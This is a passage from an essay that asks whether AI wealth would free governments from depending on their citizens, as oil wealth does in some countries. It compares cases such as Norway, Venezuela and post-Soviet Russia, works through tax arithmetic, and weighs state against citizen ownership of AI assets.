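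Eibl and Hertog also couldn't test whether unthreatened oil rulers treat people worse than rulers without oil do, which is the part of the theory closest to the intelligence curse. Equatorial Guinea is a vivid example, but one country can't show that unthreatened oil rulers usually neglect their people.

### Welfare without a say

Omanis got schools and clinics, but not the power to remove the sultan or control his budget. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers prefer welfare to representative institutions because welfare lets them keep control of policy. Repression also increased after these threats, in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike. So good services may be a sign that a ruler once feared his people, but not that the people have political power now.

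Oman's left-wing movements had almost vanished by the end of the 1970s, yet the government went on providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare states tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. This is encouraging for people who would depend on a government's generosity after losing their economic leverage. But it also means the sultan still had something to fear from cutting services, so we can't infer from Oman what a ruler would do if revolt were impossible.

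The theory predicts that an autocracy that gained AI revenue would neglect its people unless an organised movement threatened the government, in which case it would provide generous welfare. Neglect would be more likely if AI made revolt rarer, as Carvalho expects. AI soldiers would also shrink the winning coalition. The ruler might still be generous because it would cost him little, but Equatorial Guinea's government could have saved many children cheaply and did not.

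A frightened ruler might also share too little. Cordella and Onder (2020) find in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it.

### Norway had the institutions first

When companies struck oil off Norway in 1969, the country already had a long-established democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption. Its courts worked, and its newspapers scrutinised the government. The politicians who decided how to use the oil money had to answer to voters who could remove them from office.

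The Norwegian state puts its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Parliament decides each year how much to take out for the national budget. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments assumed a return of 4 percent a year until 2017 and have assumed 3 percent since. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*, the fund earned 4.3 percent a year between 1998 and 2025, after inflation and costs. At that rate, the fund would keep growing if the government took out 3 percent a year, even without any new oil money.

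The finance ministry sets the investment strategy for Norway's oil fund, and the central bank manages it. No Norwegian owns a share of it. On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about $2.3 trillion (Jornal Económico, *Noruega*, 2026). That is roughly $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Spending 3 percent of the fund a year would provide about $12,000 per person.

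Norway's oil fund now gains much more from its investments than from oil. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* records a return of 1,753 billion kroner and new deposits of 89 billion for the first half of 2026. About 72 percent of the fund is in shares. Norway is therefore starting to resemble a country that lives partly on dividends from foreign companies. This may make it a closer parallel to public ownership of AI companies than an ordinary oil state is.

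Norway shows that a democracy can manage an enormous windfall for the public without giving anyone a personal share. Collective ownership has one advantage, since Norwegians can't sell their stake as many Kuwaitis did. But the spending guideline is only a political agreement, and a parliamentary majority could abandon it and empty the fund. The money's protection comes from broad support for the guideline among the parties and from voters, who would probably punish a government that broke it.

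Norwegians also still do the country's work and pay most of its taxes, so Norway can't show whether voters would keep control of the fund if the government stopped needing their work and taxes. It still gives good reason to think that an established democracy could handle a moderate amount of AI revenue, particularly if it agreed on the rules before the revenue grew large.

An autocracy would find Norway's example hard to follow. Advisers sometimes blame the resource curse on a lack of accountability and tell the state to set up citizen oversight. But *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* points out that the institutions that let a ruler misuse the money also let him block the reform.

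### When oil money reassures the rich

Oil might also help democracy by reducing the taxes that the rich would pay under it. If they oppose democracy because poorer voters will tax them, they should object less when oil pays for the schools and hospitals those voters want. Dunning makes this argument in *Crude Democracy*, but accepts that oil can also encourage dictatorship, because it makes controlling the government more profitable and so gives people a reason to seize power. Which effect is larger depends on the country.

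A simpler model than Dunning's own shows why. Suppose voters want public spending of $G$ and oil pays for $R$ of it, with taxes covering the rest. The rich earn a share $s$ of private income and pay the same share of the taxes. If they staged a coup, they would stop paying these taxes and could also take a fraction $a$ of the oil money for themselves. As long as $R$ is no larger than $G$, their gain from a coup is

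$$s(G-R)+aR = sG-(s-a)R.$$

More oil reduces the rich's gain from a coup if $s$ is larger than $a$, which is more likely where the rich have a large share of private income. Suppose voters want $10 billion of spending and the rich could take 30 percent of the oil money. If the rich earn 60 percent of private income, $4 billion of oil money lowers their gain from a coup from $6 billion to $4.8 billion. If they earn only 20 percent, the same oil money raises their gain from $2 billion to $2.4 billion.

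Oil can also help only up to a point. Once it pays for everything voters want, the rich pay no tax, so more oil can't make democracy any cheaper for them and only makes power more valuable. With $30 billion of oil money, a coup would be worth $9 billion to them, however unequal the country was.

Ross, whose own statistical work had suggested that oil harms democracy, endorsed Dunning's book and summarised its conclusion that oil may foster democracy where inequality is high and hinder it where inequality is low. This might help explain why Latin American oil producers have often been more democratic than Gulf ones. According to *“Crude Democracy” Book Review* (2017), Dunning looked for the democratic effect in Latin America because the region combined high inequality outside the resource sector with low dependence on resources.

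Dunning's argument depends on the rich not owning the resource. Taxing foreign oil companies, or running a state oil company, needn't take anything from a country's landowners and industrialists. But if the richest people in a country owned its AI companies, taxing those companies would be the kind of redistribution they fear, and AI would give them more reason to oppose democracy. AI revenue would be more likely to reassure the rich, as Dunning describes, in a country that taxed foreign AI companies or already owned a public stake in them.

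### Venezuela after the theory

Venezuela is Dunning's main case. It became a democracy in 1958 and remained one while most of South America fell under military rule. Dunning argues that oil money made the elite less inclined to oppose democracy, and that conflict over redistribution should grow when oil income falls. That fits what happened after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. Army officers attempted two coups in 1992, and in 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, who had led the first attempt and promised to share the oil wealth with the poor.

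The following decade fits less well. Oil prices rose sharply, which should have calmed the conflict, but Venezuelan politics stayed bitterly divided. Chávez gained control of the courts and in 2009 won a referendum that abolished term limits. He paid for popular social programmes partly with the state oil company's money, outside the normal budget.

Shortly after Hugo Chávez won re-election in October 2012, Caracas Chronicles' *Luis Pedro's Turn of Phrase* (2012) argued that researchers were asking the wrong question about oil and democracy. According to the post, oil in a country like Venezuela gives those in power so many ways to hand out money that voting stops being a realistic way to remove them, even if democracy doesn't end. The post also quotes a columnist who remarked that Venezuela does have free lunches, because the person paying is an outsider who doesn't count in domestic politics.

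By the time oil prices fell in 2014, Venezuela's government had already used the boom to take over the institutions that might have stopped it. That weakens a possible defence of Dunning, which is that the clearest break with democracy came after prices fell. The opposition won control of parliament in 2015, but judges loyal to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, stripped it of its powers. In 2024 the electoral authority declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results, while the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that he had lost by a wide margin.

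Dunning's model is about a rich elite that might overthrow a democracy, while the danger in Venezuela came from an elected president. Oil may have protected Venezuelan democracy from the rich for decades and then helped a president dismantle it. An established democracy with a lot of AI revenue would face the same risk if its leader could decide who got the money. Norway reduces that risk. Its parliament votes on withdrawals in an open budget and its central bank manages the investments, so no minister can hand out money from the fund before an election.

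## Is AI wealth enough like oil wealth for the comparison to hold?

Premise 3 is that AI would bring governments revenue that doesn't depend on their citizens, and would also replace the workers, soldiers and officials those governments rely on. Simple arithmetic supports the revenue claim if AI takes over most paid work. But oil states usually own their oil, whereas private companies own most AI and could move much of what they earn abroad. Governments might therefore come to depend on a few AI companies, rather than on almost nobody at home, as some did with oil.

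### A budget before and after automation

Suppose workers earn 60 of a national income of 100 and pay 30 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital earn the other 40 and pay 20 percent. AI then triples national income, but workers' earnings halve. Tax rates stay the same.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' earnings, taxed at 30% | 60 | 30 |
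| Capital income, taxed at 20% | 40 | 270 |
| Government revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Share of revenue from work | 69% | 14% |
| Extra revenue if workers earn 10% more | 6.9% | 1.4% |

Schools that raised earnings by 10 percent would have added 1.8 to a budget of 26 before automation, but would add 0.9 to a budget of 63 afterwards. The government could afford schools more easily but would have less financial reason to build them.

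The government could need workers less even if they didn't become poorer. If they still earned 60 after automation, revenue would be 66, and 27 percent of it would come from work. Better schools would still bring in 1.8, so a government that only compared costs with returns would build them. Drago and Laine's claim that powerful actors would stop investing in people therefore depends on wages falling. The power workers gain from being able to withhold tax depends on their share of revenue, because losing their 18 in tax hurts a government that collects 66 much less than one that collects 26.

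Rich countries today look like the first column. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. These figures probably overstate labour's share a little, because they seem to include all personal income tax, some of which is paid on dividends. Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, taxes on goods and services nearly a third, and corporate taxes only about an eighth.

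### Taxing what people spend

As labour's share of income falls, a government can't make up the difference by taxing wages more. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most it could raise this way. A higher rate takes more of each dollar but discourages people from working, so beyond some point revenue falls. If $s$ is labour's share of output and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls, the maximum revenue from taxing work, as a share of output, is

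$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the maximum tax revenue is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent. When labour's share is 10 percent, as in the automated economy above, the maximum is 9.5 percent of output and would require a tax rate of 95 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. A steady tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already own. Someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods whether the government adds a 25 percent sales tax or takes 20 percent of her money before she spends it, and whether the $100 came from wages or an inheritance. As wages shrink, more of the tax therefore comes out of wealth. A sales tax also does not reduce the reward for saving, while a tax on ordinary investment returns discourages people from building up capital. In an economy with no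 human labour, a very high sales tax and equal payments to everyone could make consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment.

At rates that high, people would evade the tax or do for themselves what they would otherwise buy. A sales tax makes a dishwasher more expensive, for example, but doesn't apply to washing up by hand. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments might then need some tax on capital income too. They estimate that replacing all current American taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

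Their paper is about efficiency and equality rather than accountability, so it does not address whether a government that taxed spending would still need its citizens, though it would to some extent. Suppose the workers in the automated economy spend all of their 30, while the owners spend 90 and reinvest the rest. To raise the same 63, the government would have to take just over half of all spending, which means a sales tax of about 110 percent. Workers would then pay a quarter of the total instead of 14 percent, because they spend everything they earn. A 10 percent rise in their earnings would add 2.5 percent to revenue, more than the 1.4 percent before but far below the original 6.9 percent.

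A consumption tax creates this dependence only on people whose income doesn't come from the government. If a woman lives on a state payment of $1,000 a month and spends it all, a 25 percent sales tax returns $200 to the government, which would still save $800 a month by stopping the payment. If her $1,000 came from shares instead, the government would collect $200 from her each month and would lose that revenue if she became poor.

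It may also do little to make her watch what the government does. The link between taxes and accountability seems to hold mainly for taxes people can see, and people may barely notice sales taxes because shops collect them a few cents at a time.

### Private companies own the rent

For much of the twentieth century, American and British companies pumped Middle Eastern oil under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. Governments in the region received much less of the oil money than they do now. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's AI companies with those oil companies before governments nationalised the industry.

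If that is the right comparison, the best evidence for a political resource curse doesn't yet apply to AI, because Andersen and Ross found the effect only after about 1980, when governments had taken over most of the profits. A government that taxed AI heavily or nationalised AI companies to share the wealth would be moving towards the arrangement under which oil wealth seems to have been harmful. That might still be right, but the government would first need to settle who controlled the money. Private ownership doesn't guarantee safety either, since American states with privately owned oil and coal also had less competitive elections.

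Private companies may not be earning much rent from AI models, because they have to keep paying for better ones to stop customers leaving for a rival. An AI company that stopped training new models would probably lose most of its business within a year or two, whereas an oil company that stops exploring can still sell the oil it has found.

The accounts of Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, suggest that the money is going elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. The company had also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments,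 $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

Much of what AI companies spend goes to computing, and therefore to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use. In its fiscal third quarter, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, so it is almost certainly earning rent. But some of the profit rewards investors for a risky bet on AI chips that paid off, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that tax collectors would struggle to separate this reward from rent.

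Even if the United States took all of Nvidia's profit, about $260 billion a year at that rate, it would raise only about a twentieth of what the federal government already collects. The Saudi government, by contrast, gets more than half of its revenue from oil.

### Could competition remove the rent?

AI costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that this can favour a few dominant firms, because a company with the best model can serve millions more customers cheaply. But cheap copying also helps competitors if someone gives a good model away. Several companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The best of these come from China and are some months behind the leading American models.

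A few months' lead may not be worth much. Suppose a company's model does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $5 to run. With no competitor, the company could charge almost $100 and keep almost $95. Now suppose an open-weight model also costs $5 to run but does the job less well, so the result is worth $80. The customer gains $75 by using it, so the company can charge no more than $25 for its own model and keep $20. However valuable AI becomes, the company's rent depends on how much better its model is than the open-weight one.

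Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that with enough competition AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", which would help small businesses. Otherwise, he said, a handful of companies might take most of the gains, and labour's share of income would go on falling.

Competition would protect people from a few very powerful AI companies, but it wouldn't protect their jobs, because it would make AI cheaper and cheaper AI replaces workers faster. Someone, perhaps the owners of factories, land and power stations, would still receive the 270 of capital income in the automated economy, and the government could still live on taxing it. This is true even in Korinek and Lockwood's economy without labour, where capital earns only the normal competitive return. "Rentier" would no longer be strictly accurate, but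 the government would still have little need for its citizens' taxes.

### Customers at home

Beblawi thought it crucial that an oil state's money comes from abroad, because rent earned at home requires a productive class at home to pay it. AI companies sell to domestic businesses as well as foreign ones. Those businesses employ people and sell to people who earn wages, so if the United States government taxed AI companies today, it would, unlike Kuwait's, still rely indirectly on a working population.

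Defenders of the comparison can answer that the productive class could consist of machines. Drago and Laine expect companies to keep trading chips, energy and land with one another, and selling to whoever still has money, once most people no longer matter as customers. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version, in which an AI system owns all the capital and spends its income on its own goals or on more capital. That economy grows without selling anything to ordinary people. The model shows that the idea is coherent but does not estimate how likely it is.

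A company that replaces its staff with AI saves all of their wages, but when those workers have less to spend, most of the lost sales are other companies'. The prospect of losing customers therefore gives each company little reason to keep paying people. Companies could all end up worse off this way and still have no reason to stop unless a government intervened.

### Wealth that can leave

Governments could seize so many oil fields because oil fields can't be moved. A trained AI model is a set of files, which its owner can copy to another country in hours while booking the profits in a third country. Data centres are harder to move, but their chips become outdated within a few years, and the company can build its next centre elsewhere.

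Mobile wealth gives its owners political influence, as it did for the merchants in Bates and Lien's theory. In the automated economy, owners of capital pay 54 of the 63 the government collects in tax. If they could credibly threaten to move a third of their income abroad, they would put 18 at risk, twice what all the workers pay. Dorrell warns that a government living on taxes from big technology companies might start to answer to a narrower group of corporate interests. He also cites International Monetary Fund researchers who modelled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain and found that it would cost the country more than twice as much income as it raised.

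AI companies' mobility makes AI wealth unlike oil wealth, but the difference offers citizens little comfort. Once a government has nationalised its oil, it can ignore the oil companies as well as its taxpayers. A government that depended on mobile AI companies would have to bargain with them, but this would restrain it for the benefit of the companies' owners. The owners could extract more from some governments than from others. The United States can tax companies based there and restrict exports of the chips they need, so it has much more bargaining power than Belgium.

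### AI doesn't run out

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil version partly because AI won't run out. AI does need constant reinvestment, since chips wear out and models quickly become outdated. But if machines can do the reinvesting too, the government never needs its taxpayers again.

Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital owned by a few people, or by AI systems themselves, to a growing tree. The owners would already have more than they could want to consume and would reinvest nearly all their income, so a sales tax would miss most of it. The government would have to tax the capital directly and decide how much to harvest each year. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year would grow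 by about 15 percent after this tax. With a different but standard assumption about how people weigh present against future consumption, the best tax rate is about 11 percent, and the capital would still grow by nearly 7 percent a year.

This would be a better windfall than oil, because the government could spend more every year without exhausting it. But Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that wants to spend the income on its people. The example of the oil states makes it uncertain whether a government with such an income would still want to.

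The defenders also reply that oil money can pay a police officer but can't replace him, whereas AI might. This is a serious point, but studies of oil states can't support predictions about a government that doesn't need human officials. The argument has to rest on reasoning about what rulers would do if they no longer depended on officials, and on the guess that AI will become able to replace them.

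### Countries with no AI companies

Most countries host no leading AI company, so they would buy AI rather than sell it. Yew and colleagues point out that foreign oil companies contracted with governments for access to their oil, whereas AI companies want to sell to governments. Nvidia and others now market "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, cloud services and language models that a country can supposedly call its own. Yew and colleagues think such deals could leave buyers as dependent on foreign companies as oil concessions left the oil countries. One of South Korea's reasons for building national models was that OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan.

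For these governments, AI could reduce tax revenue, the opposite of an oil boom. Suppose a bank replaces clerks who cost $10 million a year with an AI service that costs $2 million, bought from abroad. At the tax rates used above, the government loses $3 million in tax on wages. The bank's profit rises by $8 million, which brings in $1.6 million in tax, so the government is $1.4 million worse off and may have unemployed clerks to support. If competition forces the bank to pass the savings on to its customers, the government loses the $1.6 million too, though it may collect some sales tax when customers spend the money.

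A government whose country hosts no AI companies would have no windfall to free it from depending on its citizens, but it would also have less to offer them. It might come to rely on loans or on aid from countries that do host AI companies. Aid is a windfall too, so the argument from oil states could still apply.

### How things stand in late 2026

American workers' share of income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could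 be the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

AI can't have caused most of the fall in labour's share since 2000, because most of it came long before businesses could buy anything like today's models. Labour's share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, although he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced people in some sectors.

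The trend is also a poor guide to when the automated economy might arrive. Labour's share would take about a century to fall to 10 percent at its average pace of decline since 2000, but 12 years at the pace of the second quarter of 2026 alone, when it fell by 0.9 percentage points.

Output per hour is also growing at an ordinary rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the increase for the year to the third quarter, which is close to the average since the Second World War. Output per hour would take 53 years to triple at that rate, but six years at the 20 percent a year that some AI forecasters expect.

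Many businesses don't use AI yet. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use it, though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

These figures fit the view of the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that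 AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that people can slow automation when they organise. Dorrell notes that striking American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automated cranes and lorries in 2024, but won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023. According to Reuters, a backlash against the speed of the AI build-out helped decide the midterm elections of November 2026.

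Defenders of the oil comparison could reply that organisations that are slow to adopt AI will lose to faster ones. A bank that keeps its clerks has to compete with one that doesn't, and new companies can start without any. Today's adoption figures can't show whether this will happen, because they mostly describe firms that were founded before capable AI existed and are still learning to use it.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, democracies have time to decide who will own and tax AI before much of their revenue comes from it. The institutional reform the three call for could then come first, as it did in Norway. But if the share of revenue that comes from work falls by a percentage point or so a year, there may never be a budget in which voters can see that the government has stopped needing them.

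## Would owning a share of AI give citizens power, or only an income?

Premise 4 is that broad ownership of AI wealth would give citizens back the leverage they lose when nobody needs their work. It would probably give them some, because taking people's income would be slower and more obvious if they owned its source, and they could use the income to fund an opposition. But most of this protection would depend on courts and elections, and governments have taken assets from millions of small owners without losing office.

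### The same money in two designs

In a hypothetical country of 10 million citizens, AI earns $300 billion a year and people earn almost nothing from work. In design A, the state owns the AI assets, keeps $200 billion of the income and pays every citizen $10,000. In design B, every citizen owns assets that pay $30,000 a year and owes the government $20,000 of it in tax.

| | Design A | Design B |
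|---|---|---|
| Owner of the assets | The state | Citizens, in equal shares |
| Paid to each citizen | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Tax on each citizen | None | $20,000 |
| Left for each citizen | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Government's budget | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| How the government gets another $50 billion | It cuts the payment to $5,000 | It raises the tax to $25,000 |

The philosopher Karl Widerquist proposed something close to design A in *The people's endowment*. Governments would build up a permanent stock of public assets, spend half the income on public services and pay out the other half as a basic income.

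A ruler who took everything citizens had left would gain $100 billion under either design, so Design B is safer only if it makes taking the money harder or riskier.

### A government that has to ask

Design B adapts a 2006 proposal by Martin Sandbu, who writes editorials for the *Financial Times*. Under his "natural wealth accounts", the state would pay citizens all its revenue from oil and other natural resources, then tax some of it back. In *Direct distribution of natural resource revenues as a policy for peacebuilding* (2012), Sandbu argues that this would improve politics even if the government taxed back every cent. He generally assumes that people would keep at least a quarter of the money, and in design B they keep a third.

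Sandbu argues that officials with less money can waste and steal less. That gives no reason to prefer design B, since the government has $200 billion in both designs. He also argues that a government that has to tax people will face more pressure to explain what it does with the money.

How much pressure depends partly on whether people can refuse to pay. Suppose a fraction $x$ of $N$ citizens refuse to pay a tax of $T$ each, and the government recovers a fraction $r$ of what they owe. It loses

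$$N \times x \times T \times (1-r).$$

If a fifth of the citizens in design B refuse to pay and the government recovers half of what they owe, it loses $20 billion, a tenth of its budget. But if companies deduct the tax before paying dividends, the government recovers everything ($r = 1$) and loses nothing. Most governments would want companies to do this, and most citizens would probably prefer it to filling in a tax return. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argues that people would see and feel the tax even if they never handled the money. If so, they would have a reason to object to the tax but still no way to refuse to pay it.

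Parliament would still have to approve the tax. Britain's income tax expires every April unless Parliament renews it. Under a similar rule in design B, a president who suspended parliament would lose the legal right to almost all the government's revenue. Companies and banks would have to either keep paying him illegally or stop. Some might stop, especially if they expected him to lose power.

The government could get around this by taxing the companies instead. Dividends would fall from $30,000 to $10,000, the tax on citizens would disappear, and everyone would have as much to spend as before. People might welcome the change as a simplification. But the government would no longer have to ask them for money, so the country would work much like design A even though citizens still held the shares. Design B therefore needs a rule against taxing AI income before it reaches citizens.

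### A loss people can see

Suppose the payment in design A falls from $10,000 to $4,000. AI income might have fallen to $240 billion while the government still kept $200 billion, or AI income might have stayed at $300 billion while the government raised its share to $260 billion. Citizens can't tell which from their bank statements. In design B, the statement would show a dividend of $24,000 and a tax of $20,000 in the first case, and a dividend of $30,000 and a tax of $26,000 in the second.

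Sandbu expects this to matter because it shows people how large and volatile the revenue is, in amounts per person they can easily understand. In design B this information comes with the dividend, so the government can't simply stop publishing it.

He also argues from loss aversion that people guard money more closely once it has been theirs. The experiments on taxes and ownership support this only weakly, and the effect Sjursen found depended on people having earned the money, which nobody in design B has.

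### Money for an opposition

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would send most income to the people who owned the machines. One remedy he considered was a "property-owning democracy", in which most people own a substantial amount of capital. He thought property gave its owner bargaining power against the authorities as well as employers, because someone with savings can get by for a while without depending on either.

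The philosopher John Rawls later adopted the term. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he objected that a welfare state can support the poor and still let a small class own nearly all productive property and use it to dominate politics. He wanted to spread ownership widely from the start, rather than let it concentrate and then redistribute income. Rawls was mainly concerned about the rich controlling the government, but Meade's point about bargaining power also applies to a government that threatens its citizens directly.

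If every citizen in the example gave half a percent of what they had left after tax, they would raise $500 million a year for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties. They could do this in design A too, for as long as the payments kept coming, but the government could punish them for it more easily. An official can stop someone's payments in design A by removing them from a list, whereas in design B the government has to freeze or confiscate property, which usually requires a court order.

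Governments sometimes get around that requirement. During protests by lorry drivers in 2022, Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts without court orders. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably and violated constitutional rights, but by then the protests were over.

### Votes in AI companies

Holmes objects that a stipend would come from wealth people "neither own nor govern", so they would have nothing to withhold. He wants democratic control of the infrastructure AI depends on, as well as public claims on the gains. Shares with control rights would be another way for people to govern AI.

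Control rights might replace some of the power people lose when they can no longer strike. If a government relied on AI companies to run its tax office and its army, shareholders could tell those companies to stop serving a president who had cancelled an election.

Small shareholders rarely control companies. Suppose better management would raise AI profits by 1 percent. Each citizen in design B would gain $300 before tax, or $100 after tax. But with 10 million shareholders, one person's vote almost never decides anything, so studying the accounts for an evening isn't worthwhile. Small investors in American companies vote only about 30 percent of their shares. Founders can also keep control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta but controls most of the votes.

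Citizens could appoint a trustee to vote for them, but if the government chose the trustee, it would control the companies much as it does in design A. AI may also reduce the influence of shareholders who do vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people stay rich because they own capital, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions in their place.

Low turnout in routine shareholder votes may be a poor guide to turnout in a crisis. Millions of people vote in national elections, even though one vote almost never decides those either. Citizen shareholders might turn out in large numbers to decide whether their companies should keep serving a dictator. For the vote to work, the managers would have to obey it before the police reached the data centres.

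### Was state ownership the problem all along?

The strongest historical argument for private ownership comes from *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), by the political scientists Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal. They argue that oil wealth does political damage mainly when the state both owns the oil and controls its production. This arrangement was common from the 1960s to the 1980s, the period that much of the research on the resource curse covers. They think many researchers therefore blamed oil for the effects of state ownership.

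They compare five former Soviet republics that started with similar institutions and then chose different ways to run their oil and gas:

- Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept ownership and control.
- Azerbaijan kept ownership but let foreign companies run much of the production.
- Kazakhstan sold much of its industry to foreign companies.
- Russia sold most of its oil industry to Russian businessmen.

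Jones Luong and Weinthal judge these countries mainly by how they taxed and spent. Where the state ran the industry, politicians could take money from it informally and had little reason to build a proper tax system. Russia's private oil companies wanted predictable taxes, and the government needed a reliable way to collect them, so both came to favour clear rules. Russia reformed its tax code in the early 2000s and set up a fund in 2004 to save some of its oil revenue.

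Critics object that governments choose who owns the oil, so whatever led to that choice may also explain the result. Jones Luong and Weinthal themselves say that rulers were more likely to keep control of the oil if they could rely on other exports and faced little political competition. Such rulers might have taxed badly and ignored their citizens whoever owned the oil. Their book also deals more with public finance than with accountability, and in Russia the tax system improved while elections became less free.

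The Russian case supports private ownership, but a few tycoons owned most of the oil. In 1992, the government had tried to spread ownership by giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers or put them into funds that later collapsed, and managers and financiers gained most of the control. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid economic transition as a warning of how quickly a few people can take over an economy.

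### Property the state can take back

A share is worth something only while courts and police enforce its owner's rights. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, used his oil money to support opposition parties, much as Meade's argument suggests a property owner could. The government arrested him in 2003 and issued enormous tax bills to his company, Yukos. By the end of 2004, a state company owned Yukos's main production business.

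Supporters of broad ownership can answer that a government would find it harder to take shares from 10 million people, who can vote it out, than from one unpopular billionaire. Pension takeovers in Argentina and Hungary test this claim. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts that held well over $20 billion and belonged to more than 9 million people. Hungary's government did much the same in 2010 and 2011 with the accounts of about 3 million people. It threatened those who stayed in private funds with the loss of future state pension rights, and about 97 percent left. In both countries the state took assets that people held in their own names and promised them payments instead, which is close to a move from design B to design A.

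Voters did not punish either government. Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, won re-election in 2011 with 54 percent of the vote, and Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary kept its two-thirds majority in 2014. AI dividends might be harder for a government to take, because people would live on them every month, whereas a pension can be decades away. The Argentine funds had also just lost money in the financial crisis, which made the state's promise of a pension look safer. Even so, these cases count heavily against the idea that millions of owners will automatically defend their property as a bloc.

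### Dependence, sales and quiet

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to share AI wealth moves the problem from the economy to the government. Citizens would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. This objection applies most directly to design A, because a government that pays for everyone's food can threaten to stop. In design B the companies pay the citizens, and if dividends are the government's main source of revenue, the government also depends on money that belongs to citizens. But the government still sets the tax, so citizens would still depend on it, though less than in design A.

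Citizens might also sell their shares, as many Kuwaitis and Russians did. At a yield of 5 percent, shares that pay $10,000 a year after tax would sell for about $200,000, which would tempt someone in debt. Sellers who had spent the money would have no wage to fall back on. The government could ban sales, but then citizens couldn't raise money against their shares in an emergency, such as a legal fight with the state.

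A dividend might also keep people quiet, as the spending effect predicts. Sandbu says that new leaders who lack legitimacy might use direct payments to win support, much like patronage except that everyone would benefit. A secure dividend should produce less obedience than a revocable one, because people can criticise the government without risking their payments. But even a secure dividend could make people defend the AI companies. If a safety law reduced AI profits by 10 percent, each citizen in design B would lose $1,000 a year after tax, and many might vote against the law for that reason.

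### Would property survive full automation?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider an economy where AI and robots can do all human work. Almost all income would then go to owners of capital, and ownership is already very unequal. The Gini scale runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75, and holdings of public company shares more than 0.9.

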